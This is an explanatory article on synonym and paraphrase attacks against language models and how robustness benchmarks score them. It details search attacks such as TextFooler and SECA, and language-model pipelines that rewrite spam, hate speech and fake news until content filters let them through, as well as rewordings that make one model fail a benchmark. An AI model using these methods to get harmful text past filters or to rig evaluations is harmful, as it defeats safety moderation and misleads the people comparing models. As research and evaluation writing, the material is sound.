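# Synonym and paraphrase attacks on language models: what robustness benchmarks measure and miss

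## Synonym and paraphrase attacks, and how robustness to them is scored

A synonym or paraphrase attack rewords a language model's input without changing its meaning, then checks whether the model now gives a wrong answer. Researchers developed these attacks in the late 2010s to test text classifiers, programs that sort text such as film reviews or news stories into a few categories. They have since applied them to chat models, to the question sets used to rank those models, and to software that turns plain English into database commands. A model that keeps giving right answers under such changes is *robust* to them. Its measured robustness depends on the scoring method, and common methods can give scores that differ by tens of percentage points on identical answers.

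*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source library of attack code, gives an example of a successful attack. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated a snippet of a film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", as positive with 99% confidence. An attack named TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier switched to negative with 100% confidence. This is *synonym substitution*, which replaces single words with words of similar meaning and keeps the sentence structure. A *paraphrase* rewrites the whole sentence or passage, so the same review might become "The actor did not put a foot wrong". *Rewording* covers both. Synonym substitution is strictly a simple kind of paraphrase, and it is easier to automate because a program needs little more than a list of similar words.

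### Where wording enters

A *language-model interface* is any point where text reaches a model or a system built on one. Examples include the user's question, a developer's standing instructions, the answer options in a multiple-choice test, and a plain-English request that software converts into a database query. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, describes instructions in ordinary language as the most common way to use these models and notes that a slight rephrasing may change the output.

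*Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) gives an example from document search. A language model rewrote the query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" as different people might: a scientist, a curious child, a non-native speaker, and someone talking to a voice assistant. With ANCE, a neural search system, the quality of the top ten results (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.35 for the original query, 0.63 for the voice-assistant version and 0.10 for the child's. BM25, an older formula that matches keywords, scored 0.23 on the original and zero on the scientist's version. These scores come from a single query picked as an example, so they don't show an average effect.

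Wording also matters when one model grades another's answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested four paraphrases of the grading instructions, written by Claude 3 Opus. The paraphrases shared few words but scored 0.93 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where researchers often treat 0.80 as high. Even so, each grading model's judgments were inconsistent from one version to the next. Human annotators rated how closely each pair asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. That is high but short of identical, so part of the inconsistency may come from instructions that asked for slightly different things.

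### Reasons for testing with rewordings

The main argument is that inputs with the same meaning should get the same answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $f(x) = f(T(x))$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $T$ any rewriting that preserves meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues argue that when a model solves a problem in one phrasing but fails in another, it is unclear whether the model understood the content or relied on surface cues.

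The principle has limits. Faghih and colleagues themselves exempt open-ended work such as summaries and creative writing, where variety may be welcome. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point to tasks in which the right answer depends on the words themselves. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to sort modern from Early Modern English. Synonyms also seldom match exactly. *The Ways of Words* (2023), a study of how word choice affects readers, gives the example of "star" and "maven", which the lexical database WordNet groups together but which tend to draw different responses from readers. A wrong answer therefore counts against a model only if the reworded input still has the same correct answer, which somebody has to check.

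People also phrase the same thing differently from one another. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use, and in every area the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Technical users vary their wording too. *QUICKAR* (2018), a paper on searching program code, cites three questions about memory leaks that users of the programming site Stack Overflow had linked or marked as duplicates, although each used a different verb ("create", "cause" and "track"). A test that asks each question in one wording covers only one of the many ways people will ask it.

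Real users differ in more than how they phrase their requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes heavy users who repeatedly send the same template and light users whose requests cover more subjects and kinds of task. This description is based on a reading of 30 pairs of prompts, so it is tentative.

The remaining reason concerns benchmarks, the published question sets on which developers compare models. Many of these questions are on the public web, so a model may have seen them word for word in training and may answer from memory. Rewording the questions is an easy way to check for this. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports this check on ARC, a set of school science questions, with two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage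 points on the reworded versions. Memorisation would produce a drop like this, but so would rewording that made the questions harder or made them faulty. Test designers can rule out some other explanations. For example, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) keeps the answer options in their original order, so that only the phrasing of the question changes.

### Attackers and ordinary users

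A model can do well on typical wordings and very badly against an attacker, who keeps trying new wordings until one makes the model fail. For example, a spammer may rewrite a message until it passes a filter, so the filter's owner needs to know how the filter handles the worst wording. Ordinary users write whatever comes to mind, so the relevant measure for them is how often typical wordings cause a failure.

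Faghih and colleagues present their test as one of ordinary use. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases without trying to cause failures, and the researchers regard the result as a conservative lower bound on the variety that real users produce. That seems right for the range of phrasings but less clearly right for the failure rate, because they discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, and many real users' phrasings will overlap more than that.

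The distinction blurs when a user has a stake in the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examines whether models can help judges determine the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. It tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, asking about each scenario in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, both possible judgments appeared at least once among the nine answers. A user who wants a particular judgment can therefore usually get it by rephrasing the question, which the paper calls "prompt shopping". Nine variants give many chances for a stray answer, though, so this result does not mean that the answers split evenly.

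Chat models add a complication because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same wording differently on two occasions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares this variation with the variation between wordings, at the same level of randomness. In 11 of 12 settings, answers to two different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. So wording has an effect of its own, but more than a third of the disagreement in that case would probably have appeared without any rewording. With the randomness switched off, repeated runs still differed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings.

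### The general form of an attack

Attacks of this family have a common structure, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues set out in 2020. Take a model $F$ and an input $x$ that $F$ gets right. The attack looks for an altered input $x_{adv}$ such that

$$G(F, x_{adv}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_1(x, x_{adv}) = \dots = C_n(x, x_{adv}) = 1.$$

The goal function $G$ equals 1 when the attack achieves its goal. The goal may be to produce any wrong label, one particular wrong label or, against a translation system, a translation in which every word has changed. Each $C_i$ is a *constraint*, a rule that a rewording must satisfy to count. The usual constraints concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original text, and whether a reader would suspect tampering.

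Besides a definition of success, an attack needs a *transformation*, which proposes candidate rewordings (such as a word's neighbours in a thesaurus), and a *search method*, which picks the candidates to try. TextFooler, for example, ranks the input's words by importance to the classifier and replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from these components for their library, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts and extends the same scheme. Separating the components lets a researcher change one while keeping the others fixed.

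A *search attack* tries many rewordings and uses the model's responses to find one that fails. Each response it obtains counts as one query, and the *query budget* caps the number of queries per input. Budgets vary widely. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues ran two search methods under TextFooler's constraints against a BERT classifier of film reviews. TextFooler's own search succeeded on 91.1% of inputs with an average of 77 queries. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate rewordings over several rounds, succeeded on 95.0% and needed about 3,226 queries. Whether the extra 3.9 percentage points matter depends on who pays for the queries and whether the system's owner would notice thousands of near-identical requests.

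The model that guides the search can also differ from the model under test. An *adaptive attack* runs a new search against the model or defence being tested, while a *transferred attack* reuses rewordings that fooled a different model.

### The scores

Suppose a test has $N$ questions, each in its original wording and in $k$ rewordings. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$ and 0 if it does not, with $j = 0$ for the original. Faghih and colleagues report four accuracies that follow from these values:

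| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original accuracy | $A_{orig} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i0}$ |
| Average accuracy over wordings | $A_{avg} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_{ij}$ |
| Accuracy in all wordings | $A_{all} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij}$ |
| Accuracy in at least one wording | $A_{any} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}$ |

The minimum is 1 only if the model answers every wording correctly, and the maximum is 1 if it answers at least one correctly. All four scores are computed on a fixed set of wordings and don't require an attack.

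Two further scores describe an attack. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the attack finds a rewording of question $i$ that satisfies the constraints and gets a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right after the attack has done its best:

$$ASR = \frac{\sum_i c_{i0}\, s_i}{\sum_i c_{i0}}, \qquad A_{attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i0}(1 - s_i) = A_{orig}\,(1 - ASR).$$

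The factor $c_{i0}$ is included because attacks are usually run only on inputs the model originally classified correctly. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run on 200 film reviews. The attack misspelled words instead of replacing them, but the arithmetic is the same. The model, an older kind of neural network, classified 157 reviews correctly, or 78.5%. The attack fooled it on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%.

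Not all papers use "attack success rate" in this way. In red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for bad behaviour, the inputs are often harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the term's meaning shifts between studies and even within them. It depends on the *judge*, the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. It also depends on how many attempts at one goal researchers count as a single result, since more attempts make a success more likely.

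An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. A model answers ten questions, each in its original wording and four rewordings.

| Question | Original wording | Rewordings answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | right | 3 of 4 |
| 7 | right | 1 of 4 |
| 8 | right | 0 of 4 |
| 9 | wrong | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0 of 4 |

Original accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The model gives 25 right answers on questions 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 1, 3 and 0 on questions 6 to 10. That makes 35 out of 50, so average accuracy over wordings is 70%. Some papers average over the rewordings alone, which here gives 27 out of 40, or 67.5%. The model answers only questions 1 to 5 correctly in every wording, so accuracy in all wordings is 50%. Question 10 is the only one it never answers correctly, so accuracy in at least one wording is 90%.

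An attacker who can try all four rewordings finds a failure on questions 6, 7 and 8. Eight questions are open to attack, so the attack success rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Accuracy under attack is 50%, the same as accuracy in all wordings, because the attack can try every rewording in the set. If the attacker instead gets a single try, drawn at random, against the same model with the same answers, the chance of a failure is 1/4 on question 6, 3/4 on question 7 and 1 on question 8. These add up to 2, so the expected success rate is 2/8, or 25%, and the expected accuracy under attack is 60%.

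Question 9 has no effect on the attack success rate, because the model got the original wrong and the attack skipped it. But it raises the average, offsetting some of the losses on questions 7 and 8. Faghih and colleagues measure this kind of cancelling with a *mismatch rate*, the share of questions on which the most frequent result across all wordings differs from the result on the original. In the example, the majority result is right on 7 questions, one fewer than the original wording, but it differs from the original result on 3 of the 10 questions. In their tests, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA by majority as on the original wordings, 16.9%, but a mismatch rate of 23.1%. They graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of those mismatches may be changes between a wrong answer and no answer. The newest of their 13 models were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3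 family, all from 2025.

Accuracy in all wordings and accuracy in at least one wording both depend on how many wordings a test includes. As wordings are added, the first score can only fall or stay the same and the second can only rise or stay the same, so scores from five wordings are not comparable with scores from nine. Guessing can also raise accuracy in at least one wording. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses independently for each of five wordings will be right at least once about 97% of the time. Faghih and colleagues treat this score as an upper bound on what a model knows, which is safer for the free-form questions they used than it would be for multiple choice.

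Testing five wordings of a prompt is more informative than sampling one wording five times. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* finds that repeatedly sampling a single prompt underestimates the capability a model can reach and overestimates how reliably it performs when users rephrase.

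## Attacks that search for a wording the model gets wrong

A search attack generates new rewordings as it runs, so it isn't limited to a fixed set that somebody thought of in advance. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example, TextFooler. Many later attacks differ from it mainly in where they get their candidate words or how they choose among them.

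### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler submits text to a model and uses only the label and confidence score that the model returns. A BERT classifier rated the film review from the previous section, "Perfect performance by the actor", positive with 99% confidence. The starting score and final replacement below match the example that Morris and colleagues published, and the figures and words in between are illustrative.

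The attack begins by measuring how much each word matters to the classifier. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the model's confidence in label $Y$ on sentence $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ for the sentence without the word $w$. As long as the label stays the same, the importance of $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

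If deleting "perfect" lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.39. Deleting "actor" might lower it by only 0.03 and deleting "performance" by 0.02. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label, which moves that word up the ranking. It then excludes function words such as "by" and "the", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

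TextFooler next looks for words to replace "perfect" using embeddings, lists of numbers that place related words close together. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together too, so TextFooler uses a set that other researchers had tuned for finding synonyms. It takes the nearest words, up to 50, whose cosine similarity to the original (a closeness score with a maximum of 1) is above 0.7. For "perfect", the list might include "spotless", "flawless", "ideal" and "perfection".

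TextFooler shortens the list with two filters. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original word, which removes the noun "perfection". The second puts each remaining word into the sentence and compares the result with the original sentence, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns sentences into vectors. TextFooler discards any word that brings the similarity below a threshold.

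The classifier then scores the sentence with each surviving word. Suppose it is still 97% confident that the review is positive with "flawless" but labels it negative with "spotless". The attack stops with "Spotless performance by the actor". If several words flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. If none does, it makes the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking, "actor". The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without flipping the label.

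In the published pseudocode, the similarity filter compares each candidate sentence with the current, partly altered one, but the paper's text describes a comparison with the original. If the filter follows the pseudocode, a long text could drift from its original meaning through a series of small changes that each pass.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset. On film reviews averaging 20 words, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of about 87%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, and used 166 queries on average. On reviews averaging 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and 1,134 queries. Across their classification datasets, the attack on BERT used an average of five to nine queries per word. The older neural networks they tested did worse, with accuracies of about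 3% on the short reviews.

The average similarity between original and altered text was 0.86 on the long reviews but only 0.65 on the short ones and 0.57 on news items, so the altered text may not have kept the original meaning. TextFooler's success rate falls steeply when researchers tighten its constraints. Jin and colleagues chose 50 candidates and the 0.7 cut-off by trial, noting that a longer list or a lower cut-off would give more varied candidates but weaker synonyms. The success rate therefore depends on these two settings as well as on the model. The BERT model in these tests had 110 million parameters, which is very small by present standards, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

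### Other searches and other sources of words

TextFooler never undoes a replacement, so it can miss two replacements that work only in combination. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a genetic algorithm that can find such pairs. It keeps a population of altered sentences and scores each one by how close the model comes to giving it the wrong label. Higher-scoring sentences are more likely to become parents. A child sentence takes each word at random from one of its two parents and then receives a further replacement, so it can combine useful changes from both.

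Candidates again come from embeddings, but a language model also ranks them by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the attack keeps only the best few. The version in Morris and colleagues' library keeps a population of 60 sentences, runs for at most 20 generations, considers eight candidates per word and changes no more than a fifth of the words. The drawback is the number of queries. In the comparison described earlier, a genetic search used about 42 times as many as TextFooler's own search.

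Both attacks depend on confidence scores, which many deployed systems don't return. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a search that needs only the label. It picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces those words with synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. The resulting sentence is usually clumsy, so the attack then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original sentence. A genetic algorithm refines the result.

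BERT-Attack, from 2020, gets its replacement words from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. For "____ performance by the actor", such a model might offer "brilliant", "fine" or "poor". These words suit the sentence better than words from a fixed list, which are chosen without regard to context. But a word that fits the blank may not mean the same as the original, so the attack also needs a filter for closeness of meaning.

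That filter is imperfect in these attacks. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that its attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model and dataset, with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler. It also lists as a shortcoming that some of its candidates are not synonyms of the words they replace. In some of the "successes", the classifier's output may therefore have changed correctly because the meaning of the text had changed.

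### Attacks that rewrite the sentence

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues went beyond replacing words in their 2018 paper, *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. They trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence to fit a given outline of a grammatical structure. For example, "The actor was perfect in every scene" might become "In every scene, the actor was perfect". The attack rewrites a sentence using a set of common structures and checks whether any version changes the classifier's label.

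In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for patterns of failure as well as single cases. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's prediction. From these they derived replacement rules, such as changing "What is" to "What's", and people selected the rules that preserved meaning. Each rule applies to every sentence that contains its pattern, so a developer can use it to find a whole class of errors and retrain the model on corrected examples.

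One method is limited to a fixed set of structures and the other to a list of rules. Current language models can rewrite a sentence in almost any way on request, and recent attacks use this ability.

### Attacks written by language models

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two automated attack pipelines on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. The models filtered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The attack started with harmful texts that the filter had caught, and the goal was to get them past it.

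Dynamic Deceptor, the fuller pipeline, uses four instances of a language model. One explains why the filter caught the text, a second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. If the filter still catches the text or the similarity is too low, the pipeline uses that feedback in another round, up to a limit of eight. Static Deceptor gives the first three jobs to a single instance with standing instructions. Neither pipeline needs confidence scores. On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor costs about 7 cents per input and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

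The table lists attack success rates in percent, alongside those of PromptAttack, a 2023 method in which a language model rewrites texts following fixed instructions, without feedback.

| Dataset | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic | Llama-3-70B: Static | Llama-3-70B: PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 52 | 25 | 1 | 64 | 74 | 0 |
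| Hate speech | 97 | 92 | 0 | 99 | 90 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | 75 | 75 | 0 | 86 | 60 | 0 |
| Fake news | 65 | 63 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Other spam | 47 | 44 | 0 | 61 | 75 | 0 |

The highest success rates are the least trustworthy. Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten texts and found that hateful and toxic ones often appeared less aggressive than the originals, so the filter may have been right to let them through. Some fake-news rewrites inserted fictional scenarios, and many of Static Deceptor's spam messages on Llama were short fragments that the similarity rater still scored highly. The spam results for GPT-4o look more reliable, although the rewriting often removed links and phone numbers, which a real spammer would have to put back.

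The same doubt affects the transferred attacks. Sultana and colleagues ran Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts through ready-made classifiers that had not been used in the search, and between 68% and 100% of the texts got past these too. They see this as evidence that the attacks carry over between models. But texts that had lost their harmful content would also pass nearly every filter, and the transfer rate reached 100% for hate speech, where the toning down was clearest.

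### SECA: rewording questions to elicit false answers

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) attacked question answering in *SECA*. In one example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Their questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They kept the 347 questions on which all seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability. The newest of these models was GPT-4.1-nano, from 2025.

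For each question, the search picks the wrong option to which the attacked model already gives the highest probability, and tries to raise that probability. In each round, GPT-4.1-nano proposes several rewordings of each current candidate, following randomly chosen style instructions that keep the proposals varied. The search discards those that do no better than the best wording so far. GPT-4.1-mini, which is more capable and more expensive, then compares the rest with the original question. It checks whether each version entails the other, whether the rewording adds or omits information, and whether the meaning and the correct answer are unchanged. The best rewordings that pass start the next round. For most attacked models, the search levelled off within 30 rounds.

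The researchers allowed 30 trials per question and counted an attack as successful if, in at least one trial, the model picked a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or as a misreading of the question. They applied the same rule to the unaltered questions, which makes the results much easier to interpret.

| Model | Original question (%) | After the SECA search (%) | Difference (points) |
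|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2 | 80.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 | 81.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 36.9 | 26.7 |

Without any rewording, both Llama models failed at least once on about half or more of the questions. With 30 tries per question, even a small error rate can produce this result, since a model that errs on 2.2% of its answers to every question will err at least once on about 49% of them. So most of the 81% for Llama 3 8B is not due to rewording. The commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, failed on fewer than 10% of the original questions in most subjects, and SECA raised that rate by at least 20 percentage points in most. Rewording does cause more failures, and the difference between the columns measures how many.

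Some of that difference may also come from rewordings that changed the question. Liang and colleagues report a meaning error of 0.00 for SECA, but they computed it with the same checker that had filtered the rewordings. The checker approved every rewording that two human annotators accepted, but one annotator accepted only 77% of the rewordings it approved, and the other only 68%. A search for failures may also favour the flawed rewordings, since a question whose meaning has shifted is more likely to draw a "wrong" answer.

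The successful rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used a wider vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra wording may obscure the point of the question. They did not study models that reason step by step before answering, leaving that to future work.

### Several attacks under one meaning check

Success rates are hard to compare across attack papers because their constraints usually differ. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) ran several attacks under the same final check, in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had to agree that each rewording and its original entailed each other. The target models answered questions from a supplied document, and the attacks could reword only the question. The tests used about 100 examples from each of three datasets,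 and the newest targets included GPT-5-mini and MiniMax-M2.1, both from 2025.

On Llama 3.1 8B and a dataset named FaithEval, the success rates were:

| Attack | How it rewords the question | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Replaces words with synonyms from a masked language model | 11 |
| GCG | Replaces words with the help of the model's gradients | 24 |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the question, with feedback from a judge | 32 |
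| SECA | A language model proposes rewrites, and a checker filters them | 61 |

The results differ by 50 percentage points even though the model, the questions and the final meaning check were the same each time. Part of the gap comes from how the attacks were adapted. Sharma and colleagues removed AutoDAN's genetic search, for example, so the 11% result is weak evidence of how well the original method works. GCG did even worse in Liang and colleagues' tests, where it starts by adding a string of gibberish to the question. It succeeded on 6% of questions against Llama 3 3B, while the model got 48% of the unmodified questions wrong.

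Against GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, SECA succeeded on 70% of the questions that the model had originally answered faithfully, and the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 22%. FaithEval is an unusual test, however, because its documents contain deliberate falsehoods and a model passes only if it repeats them. On the other two datasets, SECA succeeded on about a quarter of the questions. The ranking of attacks also varied by dataset. Against GPT-5-chat, SECA did better than PAIR on FaithEval (57% to 46%) but worse on a general-knowledge set (10% to 24%).

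The study also uses "hallucination" broadly enough to include needless refusals. In the tests on open models, most of the attacks steered the model towards the reply "Unable to answer". A refusal or a hedge appeared in 56% of SECA's successes on open models, compared with 23% on commercial models. A needless refusal is a failure, but it is less dangerous than an invented fact. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in similar ways.

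### Lowering one model's score and sparing the others

Most attacks aim only to make a model fail, but Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for rewordings that make one model fail while its competitors keep their scores. They used 285 MMLU questions and small open models, mainly Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024 or earlier. For the word-replacement attacks, they read each model's probabilities for the four answer letters.

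The tests began with BAE, an attack that replaces words with candidates drawn from BERT. Wordings found by attacking Qwen2-7B cut its accuracy from 74% to 52%. The same wordings cut Llama's accuracy from 69% to 60% and Mistral's from 59% to 51%. Qwen was more accurate than Llama before the attack but less accurate after it.

The researchers then added the constraint that a rewording counts only if the target model gets it wrong and the other models get it right. When Mistral was the target, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. Some larger drops in the same results are provisional because they come only from the college chemistry questions.

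In a further experiment, a separate model wrote several whole-sentence paraphrases of each question. The researchers scored a paraphrase higher if it fooled Qwen2.5-7B and left the other models' answers unchanged, then trained the paraphrasing model to prefer high-scoring versions. Qwen's accuracy fell from 81% to 75% with the untrained paraphraser and to 71% after three rounds of training. Dubrovsky and colleagues report that the other models' accuracy changed by at most two points, but their results include a four-point fall for Llama. Qwen had started well ahead, so the ranking of the models did not change.

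Raising a model's score was harder. Qwen reached 86%, but only in a set-up that gave almost no weight to protecting the other models' scores, and Llama's score fell by 16 points.

The perturbed questions often contained odd word choices, such as "altitude" in a technical context. When the researchers relaxed the requirement that two other models still answer correctly, the paraphrases drifted away from the original questions. If both models still answer a reworded question correctly, its answer probably hasn't changed, although with four options some of their correct answers will be luck. Whoever controls a benchmark's wording could cut one model's score by about ten points without making the questions obviously unfair.

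### What a search can and cannot establish

A successful search proves that a failure exists, provided that the rewording keeps the meaning and the judge is right. Each success also gives developers a concrete input to examine. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. PromptAttack succeeded on at most 1% of the texts in Sultana and colleagues' tests, and judged by that attack alone, GPT-4o would have looked almost immune to rewording. Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 47% to 97% of the same samples. Toned-down texts explain some of those successes, but can hardly explain all of them.

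The logic can be written in terms of accuracy. Let $R(x)$ be the set of all rewordings of $x$ that satisfy the constraints, and let $A_{worst}$ be the share of inputs that the model gets right in the original wording and in every wording in $R(x)$. An attack examines only some of $R(x)$, so it can miss failures but cannot invent them:

$$A_{worst} \le A_{attack}.$$

Sharma and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on how faithful models are to a document. But $A_{attack}$ is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy $A_{worst}$, since a stronger search could lower accuracy further. This bound assumes that every accepted rewording belongs to $R(x)$. A lenient meaning check accepts questions whose meaning has changed, which lowers $A_{attack}$, possibly below $A_{worst}$. A reported accuracy may therefore be too high because the search was weak or too low because the check was lenient,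 and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

The query budget also affects how robust a model appears. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested attacks on models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. The attacks tried 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 at most. With smaller budgets, the models could look misleadingly robust. The altered texts didn't have to keep their meaning, so only the lesson about budgets carries over to rewording attacks.

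A success rate also does not measure how often ordinary users would meet a failure. Suppose one wording in 200 makes a model fail on a question. A user who asks once has a 0.5% chance of hitting it. A search that tries 500 wordings at random has a 92% chance, and a guided search should do better. The experiments support the claim that a search can often find a rewording that makes a model give a confident wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly. Liang makes a broader claim in an article for his university's robotics laboratory, writing that models often fail in this way when a question is reworded.

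### How a defence's score depends on the attack

Developers can train a model to resist search attacks, but the defence's score depends heavily on which attack they test it with. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared eight defences on BERT and similar small models. They used two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, which mixes word replacement with small misspellings. They left out chat-style models because the two they tried, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, classified ordinary text less accurately than the small ones.

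The table shows some of the results for BERT. In SST2, the model must judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in SciTail, whether one scientific statement follows from another. The two middle defences are TAVAT, which alters the word embeddings during training so that the model learns to cope with such changes, and adversarial label smoothing, which trains the model to be less confident. TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, softens the model's predictions during training by an amount that depends on its uncertainty about each example.

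| Defence | SST2: no attack | SST2: TextFooler | SST2: TextBugger | SciTail: no attack | SciTail: TextFooler | SciTail: TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 92.8 | 44.5 | 32.2 |
| TAVAT | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 | 92.3 | 52.2 | 30.5 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 | 92.6 | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 93.7 | 54.5 | 49.9 |

TextFooler is a much stronger attack than TextBugger on film reviews, but TextBugger is stronger on SciTail. TAVAT raises the SciTail score by nearly eight points under TextFooler and lowers it by nearly two under TextBugger. TTSO++ scores best in all four tests that involve an attack, but its advantage over an undefended model in those tests ranges from 10 to 37 points.

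Wang and Lin kept the default settings for both attacks, so their results don't show the effect of a longer candidate list or a cap on queries. The length of the list matters because replacing two words allows 64 combinations with the genetic attack's eight candidates per word, and 2,500 with TextFooler's fifty. A cap on queries would probably make TTSO++ look more effective. With BGE-M3, a newer and larger model than BERT, TextFooler averaged 91 queries on SST2 sentences without a defense and 164 with TTSO++, so a limit of 100 would block many attacks on the defended model and fewer on the undefended one.

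TextFooler uses a model's confidence scores to choose its next word. Wang and Lin cite earlier work showing that badly calibrated scores can hide a model's weaknesses by leaving the search without useful guidance. Their method for TTSO++ is meant to correct this, but default attacks that rely on the same scores are a poor test of whether it does. A search that uses only the model's predicted labels, like the one from 2020 described above, would be a better test.

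In tests on larger models, how well a defense works also depends on the attack. Sultana and colleagues asked a language model to spot manipulated inputs. It caught every text in which an attacker had planted a command telling the classifier what to answer, but missed at least 92% of the texts from the two Deceptors. A filter for unnatural-sounding text, set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary messages, missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's texts because the Deceptors produce fluent prose. Rewording every input before classifying it restored the correct label for 22% and 25% of the Dynamic Deceptor texts that had fooled GPT-4o on the two spam datasets, but for only about 2% of the hate speech and 1% of the toxic comments.

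## Human checks on whether the altered text keeps its meaning

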